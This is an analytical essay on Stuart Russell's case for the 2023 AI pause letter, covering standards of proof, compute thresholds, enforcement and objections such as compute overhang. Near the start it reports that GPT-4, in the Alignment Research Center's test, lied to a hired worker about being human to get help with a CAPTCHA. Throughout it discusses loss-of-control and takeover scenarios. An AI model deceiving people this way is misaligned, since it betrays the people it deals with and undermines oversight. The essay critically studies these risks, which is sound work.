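Some later critics thought the episode had been oversold. Thinking Aides' *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* asks how a program that needed help with a CAPTCHA could pay for that help, and traces the payment to the debit card. The criticism is fair with respect to GPT-4's initiative, because people supplied the plan, the money and a crucial hint.

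GPT-4 still lied when an honest answer might have lost it the worker's help, and it wrote down why. The false name may have made it more likely to lie, since the researchers had already set it up to pass as a person.

The episode does not support Russell's argument, though. GPT-4 was pursuing a goal that researchers had typed into its instructions, so the test cannot show that training on human text had given it goals of its own. OpenAI had warned that the examples in the system card were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular concerns. It also reported the evaluators' conclusion that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without human help.

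The system card was public when Russell spoke, so he could have mentioned both points, but he probably did not have the step-by-step record. The Future of Life Institute worded this better in its FAQ, writing that GPT-4 "could be prompted into tricking" the worker.

### Weak planning now, loss of control later

Russell did not expect GPT-4 to escape human control. On Science Friday he said that current systems did not present that risk "as far as we know", because they seemed to have basic limitations in planning. He told the World Economic Forum that he was "not too concerned at the moment" about GPT-4 going rogue in a way that people would struggle to manage.

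Russell worried about how long the limitation would last. He said many developers were trying to overcome it, for instance by coupling a model to another copy of itself or by using the conversation as a running record of the plan. Nobody could say which attempt would succeed. He told CNN that he had been "mostly skeptical" of language models as a route to real intelligence, but now saw them as one piece of a jigsaw puzzle whose shape nobody knew.

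Russell's position had changed less since 2022 than his signature might suggest. He still thought that general-purpose AI needed more pieces, but he said its estimated date had "moved closer to the present than it was a few years ago", without naming one.

The fourth step is a question that Russell asked in nearly the same words all year: how can people keep power, forever, over systems more powerful than themselves? He asked it in the Guardian article, in radio and podcast interviews, and near the opening of his July statement to a Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023). On Science Friday he compared losing that power to a chess match against an opponent that has already thought of every countermeasure people could try. Such an opponent would need to be more capable than people and have a goal that people do not share. He said that if developers built one with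 present methods, they would have no way to ensure it was safe.

This step assumes that a system more intelligent than people would also be more powerful. The system would need money, machines and cooperative people to turn its intelligence into power, and a sceptic could hope to control those. Russell's chess comparison suggests that such control would probably fail, because a good enough player finds a way round each restriction. But the comparison assumes that the gap between the system and people would be that large, and he offered no evidence for this in these interviews.

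The question also depends on the machine having goals that conflict with people's. If a future model were extremely capable but only did what its user asked, the danger would come from the user, a danger Russell also took seriously. He told the World Economic Forum that somebody could have a language model read the social media pages of a million people and write each of them a personal message designed to weaken support for Ukraine, all "before lunch". The model would need no goals of its own and very little planning to do this.

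### Why he looked to governments

Russell also cited Bubeck, reporting in the Guardian that he had recently said, in a talk at Berkeley, that there was no possibility of all the big technology companies stopping unless governments intervened. One Microsoft researcher's opinion is weak evidence, but Bubeck worked at a company that would have had to stop. Russell's explanation for the companies' unwillingness to stop, which he gave on Science Friday, was "It's all about the money." He added that people find it hard to understand something if their livelihood depends on not understanding it. For that reason he thought little of voluntary codes of conduct when breaking them would be profitable. He also believed that the technology industry had used its economic power to prevent regulation.

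Staff at the Future of Life Institute took a kinder view of the companies. They believed the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, so a public commitment by all of them would be a relief.

If Russell was right, the letter's opening request had almost no chance of persuading the laboratories to stop voluntarily, and the part that mattered was the sentence about governments stepping in. This fits the limited hope he expressed in the Guardian, because the letter could still start a conversation among policy-makers even if the laboratories ignored it.

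Russell was encouraged by the response to the letter. He told the World Economic Forum that the situation was "much better" than he would have expected, and said that OpenAI's Sam Altman had "essentially" agreed with the letter. He then described Altman's support for strict safety criteria that governments would enforce. A person can want such criteria without wanting a pause, so Russell could count this as agreement only because of how he read the letter.

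### From training to release

The letter asked laboratories to pause the *training* of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In his first published explanation, Russell described its basic idea as being that developers should not *release* such a system until they can show convincingly that it does not present an undue risk. His wording varied on later occasions.

| Occasion | What was to stop |
|---|---|
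| The pause letter, dated 22 March | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Guardian article, 2 April | Release, until the developer shows that there is no undue risk |
| Science Friday, early April | Deployment, until developers have taken "sensible precautions" |
| Business Today, spring | "Deployment" of models more powerful than those already released |
| CNN, 31 May | Training, when he was describing the letter |
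| World Economic Forum, recorded in spring | "Development and release" of still more powerful models |

Russell talked about release from the start and used the letter's own term when describing the letter, so he did not move gradually from one position to the other. He may have thought the difference unimportant, since a company that cannot sell a model has less reason to train it, but rules on release and training cover different dangers.

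Russell's first answer on Science Friday was about present harm. He cited a report that a man in Belgium had killed himself "directly as a result" of his relationship with a chatbot. The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote more carefully that the death came after a "conversation" with a "GPT clone". A pause on training models larger than GPT-4 would not have affected that chatbot, but a requirement to show that a product is safe before release might have, so the requirement is better suited to harms of this kind.

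A rule that applies only at release is weaker than a pause on training against the danger in Russell's fourth step, because a system able to outmanoeuvre its makers could do so before it went on sale. It would already be running in the laboratory, where engineers test it and perhaps connect it to other software, as the Alignment Research Center did in a modest way with GPT-4. Only a rule that applies before or during training could prevent this. If loss of control was Russell's main concern, the letter's demand for a pause on training addressed it better than his own demand did.

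The release rule could also last far longer than the letter's six months, because it would apply to each system until its developer produced the proof, and Russell doubted that developers of language models could do so. He told CNN that because nobody knows how they work, "there's no way to show that large language models and their descendants ..." He told Business Today that six months was not enough, and told the World Economic Forum that a company whose system cannot follow the rules cannot release it.

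Taken literally, this would keep every more powerful language model off the market until someone learned to interpret one. The letter also set a high standard, calling for protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In *'A Chernobyl for AI' looms if artificial intelligence is kept unchecked* (D'Cruze, 2023), Russell described two tasks, developing reasonable guidelines and then having developers show that their systems meet them. How hard that would be depends on the guidelines, which he had not written.

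Russell could present the demand as ordinary prudence because it resembles what regulators ask of makers of aircraft and reactors. In Business Today he called it "common sense", but he was asking more of the industry than that phrase suggests, because by his own account its main product could not meet the demand.

### What depends on preference uncertainty

Russell did not separate the reasons that come from his own research from those that anyone might hold, so the division here is an inference from what each step of his argument requires. A cautious engineer who had never heard of preference uncertainty, his idea that a machine should be unsure what people want, could accept the release rule and the claims that nobody understands GPT-4, that its successors may plan better, and that firms in a race will not stop by themselves. The claim that imitation instils goals is a guess about how neural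 networks learn, and people can believe it whether or not they accept Russell's theory.

Russell's question about how to keep power over more capable systems doesn't depend on the theory either, because it only states a problem. Nor does his harshest criticism of language models, that nobody can show they are safe, which is based on the fact that people can't interpret how they work.

Russell brought in the theory when he discussed the remedy. In the Berkeley talk he repeated his case against the standard model and described the assistance game, a generalisation of the off-switch game in which the person can also tell the machine what to do and what not to do. With one person and one machine, the game reduces to a standard mathematical problem of choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden, in this case what the person wants. Researchers can solve small versions exactly, and in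 the solutions the machine accepts being switched off and leaves alone the parts of the world where it is unsure what the person wants.

Russell disliked the word "alignment" because it suggested that engineers could match a machine to people's preferences once and then let it run. He thought the machine would always be considerably uncertain about those preferences, partly because people do not know what they would want in situations nobody has met.

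The theory also explains why Russell could be "cautiously optimistic" on Science Friday. He thought there was a feasible path to solving the control problem, and an engineer without his theory has less reason to think so. She might instead hope to understand how existing networks work, and want a pause to allow time for that research. Russell also wanted developers to understand their systems, but he told Business Today that the field should start "pursuing different avenues for designing AI systems".

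Building the new foundation for AI would take longer than six months. Russell told CNN that progress on it had been slow, and that any products built on it would then have to compete in the marketplace. He cited estimates that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on it, while tens of billions of dollars were going into the old approach.

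## What the six months were meant to produce

Russell wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe, but in the spring of 2023 nobody had the job of checking the proof. The United States had only a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and the European Union was still debating its AI Act. Russell told the World Economic Forum that the technology was moving very fast while governments tend to move very slowly, and he wanted the pause so that "regulation can catch up".

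Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, gave much the same explanation that September, telling the news site Semafor in an interview that the letter was meant to give policy-makers time to catch up on safety standards (Albergotti, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, 2023).

In an FAQ published two days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute said its "central hope" was that the competing companies would stop and agree on how to proceed more safely. The letter leaves room for both this aim and government action, because it gives one set of tasks to the laboratories and another to governments.

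### Protocols for laboratories, laws for everyone

The laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, so the protocols would apply well before a product went on sale. The letter contained no proposed tests, thresholds or penalties. Its closest description of the protocols' content was a list of qualities for researchers to improve in existing systems, including accuracy, interpretability, robustness and loyalty.

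The Future of Life Institute was more specific about what it wanted from governments. It called for new authorities, tracking of computing power, liability rules and research funding. It also wanted watermarking and other ways of tracing content, to help people tell real material from synthetic and to track leaked models. Its other proposals were a system of auditing and certification, and institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI would bring.

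The letter tied only the safety protocols to the six months. It called on developers to work with policy-makers "in parallel" to speed up regulation dramatically, but set no date for this. Someone who signed mainly for regulation, as Russell seems to have done, was therefore supporting a pause that could end before the regulation arrived.

### Three standards of proof

The drafters wrote that any system following the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In criminal law, "beyond a reasonable doubt" is how sure a jury must be to convict. The term sets a level of certainty but doesn't specify how much harm a "safe" system may still do.

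In a footnote, the drafters claim "ample legal precedent" for this standard and give one example, the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. They quote the requirement that AI systems "function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety risk". The principles date from 2019, and 47 jurisdictions now endorse them, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. The OECD revised the text in 2023 and 2024, so the letter quotes an earlier version.

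The example does not support the claim. "Unreasonable risk" is about how much danger people should accept, while "beyond a reasonable doubt" is about how sure they must be. The explanation in the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* refers to consumer-protection law, which already identifies unreasonable risks, and leaves governments to decide how far that law applies to AI. It also recognises that protection costs money and that some uses of AI need more of it. OECD recommendations do not legally bind governments, so "legal precedent" overstates their status.

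The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. A carmaker knows that people will die in its cars, yet regulators accept the risk because the cars have seatbelts, brakes and airbags, and because people want to travel. The developer of a new language model may have seen no serious harm and still be unable to rule it out.

Russell's test was that a system should not present an "undue risk". This means nearly the same as the OECD's "unreasonable" risk, so he and the OECD roughly agree on how much risk is acceptable. Unlike the OECD, he would require the developer to show before release that a system meets the test. On Science Friday, however, he said that the OECD's principles "very explicitly" require systems to be robust and predictable, and require somebody to show that they present no undue risk before deploying them. He concluded that all the major governments had arguably already supported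 the letter. But the principle does not mention predictability or require anyone to show anything in advance, so the governments had endorsed the aim but not the burden of proof that Russell added.

These differences matter most to developers who cannot explain how their models work, which in 2023 included every developer of a large language model.

| Standard | What somebody must show | What a developer who cannot explain its model would need |
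|---|---|---|
| "Safe beyond a reasonable doubt" (the pause letter) | Near-certainty that any system following the protocols is safe | Evidence that rules out hidden faults, which tests alone cannot provide |
| No "unreasonable" risk (the OECD) | That the risk is acceptable for the use in question; nobody has to show it before release | Records of the data, a documented assessment of risks and, in the present wording, a way to override, repair or retire the system |
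| No "undue risk" (Russell) | A convincing case, made by the developer before release, that the risk is acceptable | Test results good enough to convince a regulator, or no release |

The OECD's standard is the easiest to meet without understanding the model. The OECD recommends traceability, which means keeping records of details such as where the data came from and how the developer cleaned it, and distinguishes this from explainability.

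Under the other two standards, the developer would have to rely on testing, which can miss rare failures. Suppose testers hold 30,000 realistic conversations with a model and see no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the model fails less than once in 10,000 conversations. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day, there could still be nearly 10,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the testers would need 300 million conversations without a failure.

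The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, but people who want to cause harm will look for conversations unlike those in the test. Similarly, ordinary play had not exposed the weakness in the superhuman Go programs.

Whether 10,000 failures a day is acceptable depends on what a failure is. If it means a bad restaurant recommendation, the system easily passes the OECD's test and probably Russell's, but if it means usable instructions for a biological weapon, the system fails all three. The three standards give much the same result for catastrophic harms, where even a small probability is unreasonable, so the choice of standard matters most for harms in between, such as poor medical advice.

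Russell's standard was worded more mildly than the letter's but was almost as strict in practice, since he doubted that any developer of a language model could meet it. He also rejected the excuse that compliance was difficult, telling the World Economic Forum that nobody would accept it from a nuclear plant operator who found it hard to stop the plant exploding.

### Policymaking in the Pause

On 12 April, three weeks after the date on the letter, the Future of Life Institute gave governments a fuller list of seven recommendations, which its staff offered whether or not the laboratories stopped. The letter had asked for a pause of at least six months, but *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) describes that request as a call for a pause "until" laboratories have protocols that make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which sets no end date.

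The institute wanted accredited outside auditors to certify high-risk systems before anyone deployed them. These included general-purpose models, models that take a large amount of computing power to train, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Auditors would test for dangers such as unethical behaviour and help with weapons. The proposal was based on the "conformity assessment" in the EU's draft AI Act, a check that a product meets set standards.

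The condition for a certificate is much weaker than the letter's standard. A developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against risk, disclose any remaining risks "deemed tolerable", and have procedures for limiting the harm from them. In the same recommendation, the staff criticised the American voluntary framework for letting organisations accept the risks they create for society. An outside auditor would make accepting risks this way harder, but the staff did not specify who would decide what is tolerable.

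**Computing power.** Governments would require developers to complete a risk assessment before using large amounts of specialised computing power. Suppliers of chips and cloud computing would have to check who their customers were, and governments would monitor data centres. Chips would carry software to alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs. The institute chose computing power because governments can measure and monitor it more easily than talent, data or algorithms, and because only a few companies supply advanced chips. American export licences already covered many of these components, but only for some destinations, and Chinese companies had got round the controls by renting computers in the cloud.

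This is the only recommendation that would let a regulator stop a system before it exists. In his Semafor interview, Tegmark, like Russell and his co-authors in 2019, wanted a regulator modelled on the FDA. Albergotti asked whether it would be too late by the time there was something to test. Tegmark answered that governments also regulate the research itself when biologists work on dangerous viruses. Albergotti objected that there had been a lab leak anyway, and Tegmark said this was a reason for stronger rules.

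The institute adopted the economist Anton Korinek's blueprint for national agencies that would decide which systems need oversight, demand impact assessments, enforce the findings and publish the lessons. It added that the agencies should keep records of accidents, such as an innocent person's arrest after a facial recognition error.

Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. If a developer had authorised the use that caused the harm, even implicitly, the victim could claim the full amount from either the developer or the company using the system. The Future of Life Institute justified this as a financial penalty for carelessness, but that is an argument for a weaker rule. Strict liability makes careful companies pay too, which gives them a reason to avoid products that are risky even when made with care. Albergotti asked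 Tegmark whether a lawsuit would come too late. Tegmark granted that it would for human extinction, but thought liability for the "lesser disasters" before then would still help create a culture of safety.

In early March 2023, Meta's restricted language model LLaMA was leaked online. The institute wanted governments to require watermarks in models' parameters or in their responses to particular inputs, so that a company could identify and sue whoever leaked its model. Watermarks would work mainly as a deterrent, because they cannot bring back leaked copies.

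Like Russell, the institute contrasted the small number of safety researchers with the nearly $100 billion it said private investors put into AI in 2022. It asked for more public money for research on making AI systems match human intentions and work reliably in unexpected circumstances, and on getting opaque models to explain their decisions. It also said that if governments built national AI laboratories, at least a quarter of the resources should go to safety.

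The last recommendation, on AI-generated content and advice, covers standards for tracing where content came from, laws that make chatbots identify themselves, and a duty to put the user's interests first. The staff gave the example of an assistant that quietly favors one airline when it books a flight. They were strictest about people with a legal duty to their clients, such as financial advisers, who would have to show "beyond a reasonable doubt" that an AI system is as loyal and careful as a human adviser. That phrase comes from the letter, but the staff used it as a test for investment advice rather than for certifying the most powerful models.

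The staff warned in the paper that AI could destabilise labour markets and political institutions, but they left out the letter's request for institutions to deal with the disruption.

### Russell's first rules

Russell was more cautious about writing rules. When the World Economic Forum asked what he was advising policy-makers, he said that he was not yet ready to name "the five rules you need to write down", but that a couple were clear.

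The first was a ban on impersonating humans, whether particular people or people in general, because everyone has a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine. He said this would outlaw business models that use fake friends or fake influencers to sell things. An automated account would have to say that it was automated and perhaps reveal who was paying for it. He wanted the rule to be global, since deceivers would otherwise operate from countries without it. He had yet to meet anyone who really objected to the ban.

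The second rule would hold machines to limits that already apply to people. An unlicensed person may not recommend treatment for a serious illness or give certain kinds of legal or investment advice, and Russell thought a company whose system did so should face similar penalties. He did not object to a licensed doctor using AI for diagnosis. Because many people cannot get a doctor's advice at all, he also suggested that a system might handle simple cases and pass serious ones to a licensed human.

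He wanted governments to enforce this with fines rather than leave it to lawsuits, just as police fine drivers for speeding without waiting until somebody is dead. He thought a company earning money from hundreds of millions of users could afford to supervise what it told them, even if it protested that supervision was expensive.

On this point Russell and the institute relied on different tools. Under strict liability, somebody has to suffer harm, trace it to the system and go to court. A fine requires only a breach, but a chatbot's breaches are harder to detect than speeding because its conversations are private. A regulator would need access to the company's records, or would have to pose as a patient to see what the system said.

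Neither rule would have prevented one of the worst harms Russell described in the same interview. When asked for documented cases of sexual harassment in universities, ChatGPT invented one, named a real person as the culprit and cited newspaper articles that did not exist. It had not pretended to be human or given professional advice. The rules would also do little to prevent loss of control. Russell presented the impersonation ban as an easy first step, a "gateway drug" that would get governments used to the idea that they could regulate the industry.

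### Why six months

The drafters gave no reason for choosing six months over three or twelve. The closest thing to a reason is in the FAQ, where the Future of Life Institute responded to fears that other countries would overtake the United States by saying that six months is "not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" This explains why a short pause would do little harm, but not why six months would be enough.

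The institute's staff wrote in the April paper that governments might not fully achieve the recommendations within six months, but they argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while policy-makers laid the foundations. That is a reasonable argument for a pause that lasts until the rules are ready. It is weaker for one that ends on schedule, because the experiments would resume with only the foundations in place.

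Yoshua Bengio, whom the staff had also consulted on the text, addressed whether a six-month break was enough in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He did not defend the number, but compared the effort to the fight against climate change, where much of the damage has already happened but every step in the right direction still helps. Russell thought six months was too short. Tegmark told Albergotti he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. If so, the exact length mattered little to him.

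None of the human-compatible AI researchers who signed claimed that the technical problem could be solved in six months. Only the letter implies it, by asking laboratories to use the pause to both develop and implement protocols that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Russell had already spent about ten years on the control problem, and he told Science Friday that after solving it, researchers would still have to persuade everyone to adopt the solution and make sure nobody built an unsafe system anyway.

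### What could be ready in time

Some of the standards needed no new science. California already had a law, in force since 2019, that required some bots to disclose what they were, and almost every country had recognised a similar right in a UNESCO agreement. Legislators could have copied the text quickly, though passing it would have taken longer. Rules on checking chip suppliers' customers, recording accidents and funding research also depended mostly on political will. So did liability rules, although lawyers would have argued over causation for years.

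A second group of measures needed engineering. The tests available to auditors in 2023 covered only the dangers that somebody had already thought of. The chip software that would report large training runs was still a researcher's proposal. Russell had a more ambitious version, in which chips would run only certifiably safe programs. He pointed out that only a handful of companies make the hardware and that they had cooperated before, to protect copyright.

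Nobody knew how to certify that a language model was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Doing so would require methods for matching systems to human intentions and explaining their decisions, which the Future of Life Institute wanted governments to pay researchers to develop. Read strictly, the institute's first recommendation therefore depended on the results of the research called for in its sixth. An audit that began after six months could usefully check that a company had run the available tests and disclosed the results, but it could not establish that a system met the safety standard.

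A government could still write the strict rule straight away and leave companies to work out how to obey it. Russell thought China had come close to this soon after the letter, when it announced regulations requiring AI systems to produce true information. Language models produce plausible text whether or not it is true, so he told the World Economic Forum that a company offering one would break the rule "every two seconds" unless it withdrew the product. He noted that some people called the regulations a ban.

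## The objection that a pause could not be enforced or would backfire

Critics of the letter asked who would enforce a pause and what would happen when it ended. A few of them shared Russell's fears but still thought a pause might do more harm than good. Others thought loss of control was so remote that a six-month pause could not make a difference.

### Who would make the laboratories stop

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because only governments could enforce it. According to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), he thought that having governments halt a technology they did not understand would be anti-competitive and set a bad precedent. He discussed the letter with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, on 7 April 2023 at the online event *Why the 6-month AI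 Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023).

In the transcript *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, Ng argues that asking laboratories and countries to slow down is not practical because they are competing to build something valuable. He says the only thing worse would be a law forcing them to slow down. He prefers more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding. The letter also asked for most of these, so he objects mainly to the halt.

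Russell also expected the companies to carry on unless governments stepped in. He and Ng drew opposite conclusions because they disagreed about whether a clumsy law would be worse than the race, as Ng believed. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), Ng explained that he considered loss of control unlikely and expected a pause to slow valuable innovation. Anyone who shares that estimate of the danger should probably oppose a pause even if it were easy to enforce.

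Bill Gates told Reuters, "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges," and found it hard to see how a pause could work globally, according to Citizen Digital's *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'*. Fortune (2023) adds that he expected large gaps in enforcement and thought companies across the world would have to agree. Gates was not neutral, since he co-founded Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, but the problem he described is real because a voluntary pause gives an advantage to companies that ignore it.

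Arati Prabhakar, the White House's science adviser, doubted that there was "a single plug" to pull. She was plainly right about AI in general, but the blogger Zvi, who supported the letter despite many reservations, offers a reply for the largest models in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. He argued that training such a model is slow and expensive and requires a great deal of specialised equipment and expertise, while a small group can do almost everything else, such as building tools on top of an existing model. He thought training was the most promising choice if governments want one point at which to control AI.

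Zvi granted that enforcing a long ban would be very costly and would protect the leading companies. He did not count this against the first six months because governments would not be enforcing that pause. This overlooks the letter's call for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. He also encountered someone who insisted that the law forbade companies to agree to a pause, which he called simply false. However, competitors who agree to hold back a product do have to consider antitrust law, which a government order would have made unnecessary.

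LeCun objected to regulating research at all. He said the call for a pause smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism" and would only reduce the knowledge people need to make AI safer. He wanted governments to regulate products that reach the public, as they do drugs, cars and aircraft. This distinction weakens the case for the letter less than he implied, because he himself described GPT-4 as product development, and the letter did not call for a pause on most research.

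LeCun and Russell disagreed more about timing. Russell wanted developers to show that a system was safe before releasing it. When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, LeCun said that a company should stop deploying a product if a small trial revealed real harm. Ng added that governments can make companies shut down their servers, whereas nobody can recall an escaped virus. A shutdown order works for a model that stays on its owner's servers, but Meta's LLaMA had leaked a month earlier, and no order to Meta could have shut down the copies.

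Ng also argued that six months is only one percent of the time needed to reach AGI, which he put at perhaps 50 years. If AGI takes five years, the pause would be ten percent. He also argued that a pause would delay valuable products and achieve very little, but these two arguments weaken each other. As Zvi pointed out, six months without training a larger model would barely change the pace of progress, which limits the harm as well as the benefit.

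### What "more powerful than GPT-4" means

On 13 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he also said OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4. Business Insider reports that he agreed with parts of the letter's thrust, and that after training GPT-4 OpenAI spent more than six months studying it and reducing its risks before releasing it.

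In the quoted remarks, Altman did not say where he would put a pause. The strongest version of his complaint is that a model becomes dangerous at several stages, and the letter addressed only one of them. Less than two weeks after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave it plug-ins, which connect it to other software. Zvi thought that if GPT-4 turned out to be dangerous, such additions would be the reason. A pause on training larger models would not have delayed the plug-ins.

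There was also no agreed way to measure a model's power. A developer can test a finished model, but by then the training is over. The Future of Life Institute had suggested measuring training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which a developer can work out in advance, but it gave no figure for the limit.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI kept secret, was about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Governments later used training compute in their own rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, and California used 10²⁶ in its 2025 law on frontier models.

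| Model or threshold | Training operations | Compared with the GPT-4 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI's own figure from 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 1/67 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | about half |
| GPT-4, Epoch AI's estimate | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| US executive order of 2023; California's law of 2025 | 10²⁶ | nearly 5 times |

None of the legal thresholds matches the letter's cutoff of GPT-4. The European one covers GPT-4 itself, and the American ones exclude models trained with up to nearly five times its compute. This mismatch matters less for these laws than it would for a ban, because they require developers to test, report or publish plans. A company just under a threshold avoids some of those duties, but under a moratorium it could keep training while a rival just above the threshold had to stop.

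The computing power that a large training run needs makes it easier to detect. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for 2022 chips. A run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations takes 2.1 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.4 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, a company needs about 27,000 chips running at once, which is hard to hide from the firms that sell the chips and the electricity. But inspecting these runs would require an authority with the right to do so, and none existed in April 2023.

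A fixed limit on compute would also become less effective as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months, after six months a developer gets 1.6 times as much from the same number of operations. Somebody could train a model better than GPT-4 with the same compute, which would obey the limit but defeat its purpose. The limit would also encourage researchers to look for such methods. To keep it effective, regulators would have to lower it as methods improve, and they would need to know how fast the methods were improving.

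### Spending the leader's margin

Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, published one of the most sympathetic criticisms. Its writer wanted to slow AI down immediately, and even more later, but noted that OpenAI might be the only company able to train anything larger than GPT-4 in the next six months. If so, and if Altman was telling the truth about his plans, the pause would not have stopped any work already under way. Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm what he said, which is one reason the letter called for a pause to be "public and verifiable".

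The writer feared that OpenAI's rivals would use the six months to train models as large as GPT-4. When the pause ended, OpenAI would face more pressure and might attempt a larger training run than it had planned. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster whose posts a reader summarised under the article, argued more generally that one clear leader is safer than several companies close together, because a leader has room to slow down when its systems become dangerous.

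If OpenAI was a year ahead, rivals working at full speed through a six-month pause would cut its lead to six months. If it was only six months ahead, rivals would catch up but not overtake it, because the pause would also stop them at GPT-4. OpenAI then could not slow down without falling behind if a later model alarmed its engineers, and it would have lost its lead at a time when GPT-4 posed little danger of escaping control.

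Zvi doubted that the loss would be serious. During a pause OpenAI could still gather data, improve GPT-4 and sell products, and he was not sure that it led in the ways that mattered. He also noted that the argument depends on the leader choosing to use its lead for safety. That is possible, and laboratories did halt some of their own training in 2026, but in 2023 no law or contract required OpenAI to use its lead that way.

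The Planned Obsolescence writer thought the most important pause was the one before training a model that could make people obsolete, and that an earlier pause was mainly useful as preparation for it. The writer preferred independent audits of each new generation of models for dangerous abilities, which would impose costs on every company. Zvi thought preparation was reason enough for an earlier pause, because laboratories that had never cooperated would be unlikely to do so for the first time in an emergency.

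Other critics worried that a pause would help China. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed it, saying it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the United States should speed up instead.

Russell was impatient with this objection. He told the World Economic Forum that people say "but China" as if it won every argument, but that another country doing something bad is no reason to do it too. He added that China had already announced stricter rules than the United States was ever likely to adopt. The second reply doesn't address Schmidt's point, because China's rules governed services offered to the public, and a Chinese laboratory could obey them and still train a larger model in private.

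The Future of Life Institute gave a better reply in the FAQ, arguing that nobody "wins" by developing a system that nobody can control. If the main danger is loss of control, the first country to build such a system gains nothing. But if the main danger is a hostile government using powerful AI that works as intended, this argument doesn't answer Schmidt's worry, and supporters of a pause have to argue instead that six months is too short for China to catch up.

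### The compute overhang

Barnett also argued that when the pause ended, a company could jump straight to a much larger model, without the smaller steps that might have given warning. During the pause, companies would keep buying chips and chipmakers would keep improving them, but no one would be allowed to use them for a very large training run. This unused capacity is called the compute overhang.

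Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. If hardware keeps accumulating at the fivefold rate during a pause of *m* months, training compute could jump by a factor of 5^(*m*/12) when the pause ends. For a six-month pause, that factor is the square root of 5, or about 2.2.

| Length of pause | Possible jump in training compute at its end |
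|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 times |
| 1 year | 5 times |
| 2 years | 25 times |
| 5 years | 3,125 times |

A jump of 2.2 times is small by the industry's standards. By the estimates above, OpenAI used about 67 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, released less than three years earlier. The jump would also bring the largest run only to the size it would have reached without a pause.

The calculation leaves out improvements in methods during the pause, which at the rate assumed earlier would raise the effective jump from 2.2 to about 3.5 times. A company impatient to catch up might also put a larger share of its chips into one run. Other omissions would make the jump smaller. Some of the yearly growth comes from longer training runs, and a company can't save up training time during a pause. Investors might also buy fewer chips if nobody could use them for the biggest models. The calculation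 also doesn't show how much more a model can do with 2.2 times the compute, which is what the worry is about.

Barnett's own example was a millionfold jump. At fivefold annual growth, that would take a pause of more than eight years, so his argument is much stronger against a long ban than against the six-month pause in the letter. Zvi took the overhang seriously for longer pauses but thought six months was too short for it to be worth worrying about.

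A government could end a long ban gradually by raising the limit a little at a time. Barnett granted that this was possible in theory but considered it risky, because something like a war might lead the United States to lift the ban overnight. He also expected people who feared a sudden jump to keep extending the ban, which would make the eventual jump larger. His argument depends on the extra time producing too little safety research to outweigh the jump. A government that shared Russell's view of the problem would be betting that the time would produce enough.

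### Too short, or without a reason to end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for two decades that a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, objected instead in Time that six months was far too short. He was glad that people were signing and called the letter a step in the right direction, but he did not sign it for that reason. He wanted a worldwide halt to larger training runs until researchers had solved the problem of aligning AI with human interests, enforced by military strikes on data centres if necessary.

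The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found this position more consistent than the letter. He was spending the year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety, and stressed that he spoke only for himself. Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, put four questions to the signatories:

- Would the same reasoning have stopped the printing press, radio or the internet?
- Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
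- How would anyone know that it was safe to resume?
- Had the signatories been ridiculing GPT as a "stochastic parrot" until the week before?

Aaronson thought Yudkowsky could answer all of these questions. He expected Yudkowsky to say that AI differs from earlier technologies because it could become to us what we are to orangutans. Yudkowsky would call a six-month pause far too short but better than nothing, and would let work resume when people understand AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why they will do nothing bad. He would also say that GPT-4 is frightening because it is so impressive.

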